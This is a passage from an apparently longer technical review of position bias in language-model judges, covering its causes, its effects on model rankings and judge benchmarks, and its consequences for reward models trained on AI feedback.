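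Across the 12 combinations of judge and material, consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90 for widely separated pairs, 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together. The 0.56 correlation was not statistically significant. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and all the texts came from education. The result also assumes that the ranking uses both orders and treats conflicting verdicts as ties.

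The argument does not help someone who needs the right verdict on one pair. For example, a researcher choosing between two experiment designs gains nothing from the judge's consistency on easier comparisons. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs also matter more when the items at the top of a ranking are nearly equal.

### How consistent people are

Language-model judges, like people, change their verdicts on close pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. For each question, the easy set had answers from six models of clearly different ability, while the hard set had six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

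Human inconsistency reached 33% on complex tasks, so people did no better than the strongest judges of 2025 and also fell short of a conflict rate of zero. The comparison is approximate because the measure combines order effects with chance, and the two may contribute differently in people and models. Graduate-level researchers spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each hard pair and 7.3 minutes on each easy one.

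### The architectural explanation

One explanation for position bias is that most language models use causal attention, in which each word can draw only on the words before it. The first answer can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Only the text after both answers, including any explanation the judge writes, can draw on both.

Position encodings, which mark each word's place in the text, also make order matter. Common types tend to weaken the connection between distant words, which can give the second answer more influence because it is closer to the verdict. Ziqi Wang, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, traced position bias to these two mechanisms. Without retraining the model, they changed its attention so that neither answer counted as coming first. Accuracy on reasoning pairs from RewardBench rose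 by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the original order had been causing some of the judge's errors.

Tampered ML offers some support for the idea that the first text changes how the judge reads the second. Even when models were right in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer when the flawed design came before the sound original. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how a model judges the original, though they say they have no clear explanation.

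A model's architecture alone does not predict how strong its position bias will be or which position it will favour. GPT-5.4-mini favoured one position when judging school texts and the other when judging essays, although its architecture was the same. Qwen3.8-27B and the typed decision models derived from it also differed in position bias. Causal attention makes an order effect possible, but training, the task and the prompt seem to determine how much order affects the verdict.

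### The indifference explanation

Another explanation is that models choose by position when they have no preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, with each pair shown in both orders. A model that picks the first option in both orders chooses each outcome once. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging the two orders counts it as an even split.

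This fits both the concentration of conflicts on close pairs and Brocai and Becker's finding that most judges had a default position for each type of text. On this view, many conflicts are ties that the judge fails to report as ties, so the conflict rate overstates how often order overrides a real preference.

Two findings show that tie-breaking cannot be the whole explanation. Judges still give conflicting verdicts when the answers are swapped even if they are allowed to declare a tie, as GPT-4 was in 2023 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was in BayesJudge, although they may simply be reluctant to use that option. Swapping the answers also often moved the typed decision models' probabilities without changing the verdict. If position only broke ties, it should not affect clear preferences, so this looks more like a bonus for one position.

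Tampered ML allows a more direct test. If Opus 4.6 had been indifferent on the pairs it got right in only one order, its correct choices should have been luck, and its reasoning should not have identified the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the reasoning for these choices and a description of the flaw, and had it check whether the reasoning identified both the altered part of the design and why it was a problem. The reasoning did so in 801 of 871 cases, or 92.0%. Across all 19 models in this check, the figure was 85.5%. Two other models regraded a sample and largely agreed, so the result does not seem to depend on the choice of grader.

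So Opus 4.6 usually had a sound reason to prefer the original design but failed to act on it when the order changed. It may still have been indifferent in some cases, since a judge can notice a flaw and consider the two designs equally good overall. The reasoning behind wrong choices suggests that models had trouble weighing the flaw. They sometimes described it correctly and then dismissed it as standard practice, or criticised a decision in one order and praised the same decision in the other. On a harder subset of the pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate in both orders when they were told in the prompt that one design contained a deliberate flaw.

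## What order effects do to model rankings and to training on AI feedback

The damage from position bias depends on how developers order the answers, whether they use an LLM judge to rank models or to train them.

### How a fixed order can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of pairs and judges the other 80% fairly. Model A's answer is better than model B's on 60% of questions. If A's answer always comes first, A wins 20% of the questions by position and 60% of the remaining 80%, for a total of 68%. If A's answer always comes second, A wins only 48%, so the better model looks worse. If the order is random, A wins 58% on average.

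More generally, let p be the share of pairs that the judge decides by position and w the share that A deserves to win:

A always first: p + (1 − p)w

A always second: (1 − p)w

Random order: ½ + (1 − p)(w − ½)

If a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons, a model that always comes second must deserve to win more than 62.5% of the time to come out ahead. If model A deserves to win 60% of the time, putting the answers in random order gives it 58% on average, which cuts its lead over an even split from 10 points to 8. Detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many questions. Judging every pair in both orders, as in Balanced Position Calibration (BPC), also gives 58% on average, but without the random variation from which answers come first.

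Real judges decide by position more often when the answers are close, which can put models in the wrong order when each is compared with the same baseline. Suppose the baseline's answer always comes first. Model C should win 30% of the time and is so clearly worse that position never matters. Model D should win 45%, but the judge picks the first answer by default on 40% of D's questions. C scores 30% and D only 27%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Random order would give D 47% and restore the right ranking. But random order can still rank models wrongly. A model that should win 60% would score 55% if position decided half its questions, and would rank below a model that should win 57% and is unaffected by position.

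### How a fixed order spoils tests of judges

Position bias can also distort benchmarks that test judges. If the better answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score.

CALM, a benchmark for twelve biases of LLM judges, always puts the better answer first. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge biased towards the first answer would look accurate on this data, so they put the better answer first in only half of the pairs. The original order could also distort CALM's tests of other biases. One test adds a fake citation to the worse answer, and a judge may appear to resist the citation only because it favours the first answer.

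RewardBench stores the preferred answer of every pair in position A. This does not affect models that score each answer separately, but it matters for pairwise judges, and Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before testing theirs. Otherwise, Cohen's kappa would have been 0 even for a judge that was right 90% of the time. If the correct label is always A, the agreement expected by chance is the share of pairs on which the judge picks A, which is also its observed agreement. With random positions, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

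### How judgments become training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score well. AI feedback replaces the people with an LLM judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Human evaluators liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback as much as those from a model trained on human feedback. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list position bias as one of the inherent weaknesses of AI feedback.

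Lee and colleagues showed the judge a text and two candidate answers, and used its probabilities of writing "1" and "2" as the label for the pair, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the scores so that the win probability they give under the Bradley-Terry model is as close to the label as possible.

Other methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and some developers use the judge's output directly as the reward.

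The reward model scores each answer separately and isn't given the order in which the judge saw them. If the order was random, labels caused by position bias look like random mistakes. Suppose A and B in the example above are two styles of answer. The biased judge prefers style A 58% of the time instead of 60%, so the reward model learns a score gap of 0.32 instead of 0.41, which is smaller but still favours the better style. If style A always came second, the judge would prefer it only 48% of the time, the gap would be −0.08, and training would push the chatbot towards the worse style. Random mistakes average out as more labels are collected, but the reward model learns a systematic mistake more precisely.

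A fixed order causes this error only if position is correlated with some property of the answers, such as which model wrote them. If both answers are random samples from the same model, showing them in the order they were generated works as well as shuffling them.

### An early measurement of bias in AI feedback

Lee and colleagues measured the position bias of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries. The largest, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and 94% of these choices were for first place. PaLM 2 S did so on 21% of pairs and PaLM 2 XS on 56%, but in those cases both models nearly always chose second place.

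To correct for this, the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. As with BPC, this turns a preference based only on position into a tie, with a label of 0.5. They also tried averaging over several sampled explanations, much as MEC does, but this lowered agreement with human preferences.

Averaging over both orders seems to have made even the most biased judge, PaLM 2 XS, useful. Human evaluators preferred a summariser trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, and one trained on labels from PaLM 2 L 71% of the time. Adjusted for summary length, both figures were 59%. But Lee and colleagues did not train a summariser on labels from a single order, so their results can't show how much the averaging helped.

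### Order effects in recent reward models

AI feedback often comes from small judges, and these still show order effects, unlike the leading judges of 2026, which show almost none on ordinary answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested RRM-7B, an open-weight reward model that compares answers in pairs. On PPE-IFEval, a test of how well answers follow instructions, it was right on 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of them. With a random order it scored 51.0%, so it could barely tell the answers apart, and position decided much of the result. On ordinary chat questions from RewardBench the gap was smaller, with 82.1% right in one order and 73.9% in the other.

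Rubric-ARM writes a list of criteria for each question and compares the answers against it. Its judge was trained with the answers in shuffled order, and across six tests its accuracy differed by at most 1.8 points between the two orders. This is a good sign, but the judge could still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total accuracy.

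Xu, Liu and colleagues also guarded against position bias when they used Rubric-ARM to train a chatbot. For DPO, they kept only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. This gives cleaner labels but probably discards many of the closest pairs. In another method, the judge compared each new answer with a reference answer in both orders, and the reward was the fraction of the two comparisons that the new answer won. If the new answers always came first, a judge that defaulted to the first answer would reward them all equally, and the chatbot would have nothing to learn from.

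### Why pointwise scoring is not exempt

Pointwise scoring avoids order effects because the judge sees one answer at a time, and Lee and colleagues found that it can work well for training. They had PaLM 2 XS rate each summary from 1 to 10 and used the rating directly as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training with a reward model based on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels.

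But many pointwise prompts include a rubric that describes what each score means, and these descriptions also have an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges with five-point rubrics. They put the descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first description, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

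The researchers then ranked four answers to each prompt, once using scores from the usual order and once using averages over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since a judge that repeats the same whole-number score leaves many answers tied, and averaging over different orders separates them. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any place in the list, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

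When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria also moved the average score on one criterion by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the score descriptions had almost no effect on their position bias, but showing them reference examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Using several random orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, and three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten.

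### Training judges to ignore order

Developers can also train the judge to prefer the same answer in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters this way. They built 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one was known, for example by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. During training, the judge wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct verdict. In one version, it received the reward only if its verdict was correct in both orders.

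The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a large benchmark of answers with checkable results, and on JudgeBench. A pointwise judge cannot have conflicts, so its row shows ties instead.

| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: conflicts or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: conflicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
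| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise, trained on the same pairs | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE, ordinary training on both orders hardly helped, while the stricter reward cut conflicts by about 8 points. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, it raised the share of pairs the judge got right both times from 39.1% to 43.9%, but it also raised the share the judge got wrong both times from 24.1% to 27.4%. The judge's average accuracy on a single presentation stayed at about 58%. On JudgeBench, the judge still did 12 points better in one order than in the other.

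The pointwise judge's large lead also depends on the scoring, which treats a conflict as a complete failure. If each conflict or tie counts as half right, as a coin toss would be on average, the best pairwise judge scores 58.3% on PPE and the pointwise judge 58.5%. The pointwise judge still leads by about 3 points on JudgeBench. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks. A developer who can judge every pair in both orders and accept some ties therefore gains little accuracy from switching to pointwise scoring.

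Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, linked the two orders more directly. In the standard training method they started from, the judge produces a group of verdicts on the same prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. They drew half of each group of 32 verdicts from each order and compared every reward R with two averages:

advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / SD of all 32 + (R − mean of its order) / SD of its order

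Suppose the judge is right in 14 of 16 verdicts when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a right verdict has an advantage of 1.3 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Training therefore reinforces right verdicts more strongly in the order where position misleads the judge.

This method raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, got right in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%, and reduced conflicts from 31.1% to 18.9%. Training on both orders as separate examples reached only 51.7%, with 22.3% conflicts, even when training took twice as long. But the new method also increased the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, from 19.7% to 24.3%, so its average accuracy on a single presentation rose by less than 2 points. The training data covered only reasoning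 problems, and the judge became worse at comparing answers for helpfulness and safety.

### From biased labels to the trained model

None of these studies tests how position bias affects the behaviour of a trained chatbot. That would require training two chatbots identically, except that one uses labels from a single order and the other uses labels from both. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not test the effect of rubric order on training, while Lee and colleagues and Xu, Liu and colleagues corrected for answer order before training their models.

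If a chatbot is trained on feedback from a judge with position bias, the effect would be hard to spot from the chatbot's answers alone. A chatbot writes one answer at a time, so it cannot learn the judge's preference for first or second place. It could instead improve less than it should, or learn to favour some property that the answers in the judge's preferred position happened to share.

Some evidence suggests that errors in the labels carry over to the trained model. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels from different prompts, and human evaluators preferred the one whose labels agreed more closely with human preferences. But the comparison covered only one pair of models, and the labels differed in more than position bias. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained one chatbot with rewards from Rubric-ARM and another with rewards from RM-R1, which is more sensitive to order. The first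 chatbot averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and answer quality, and the second averaged 52.3, but the reward models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to position bias.
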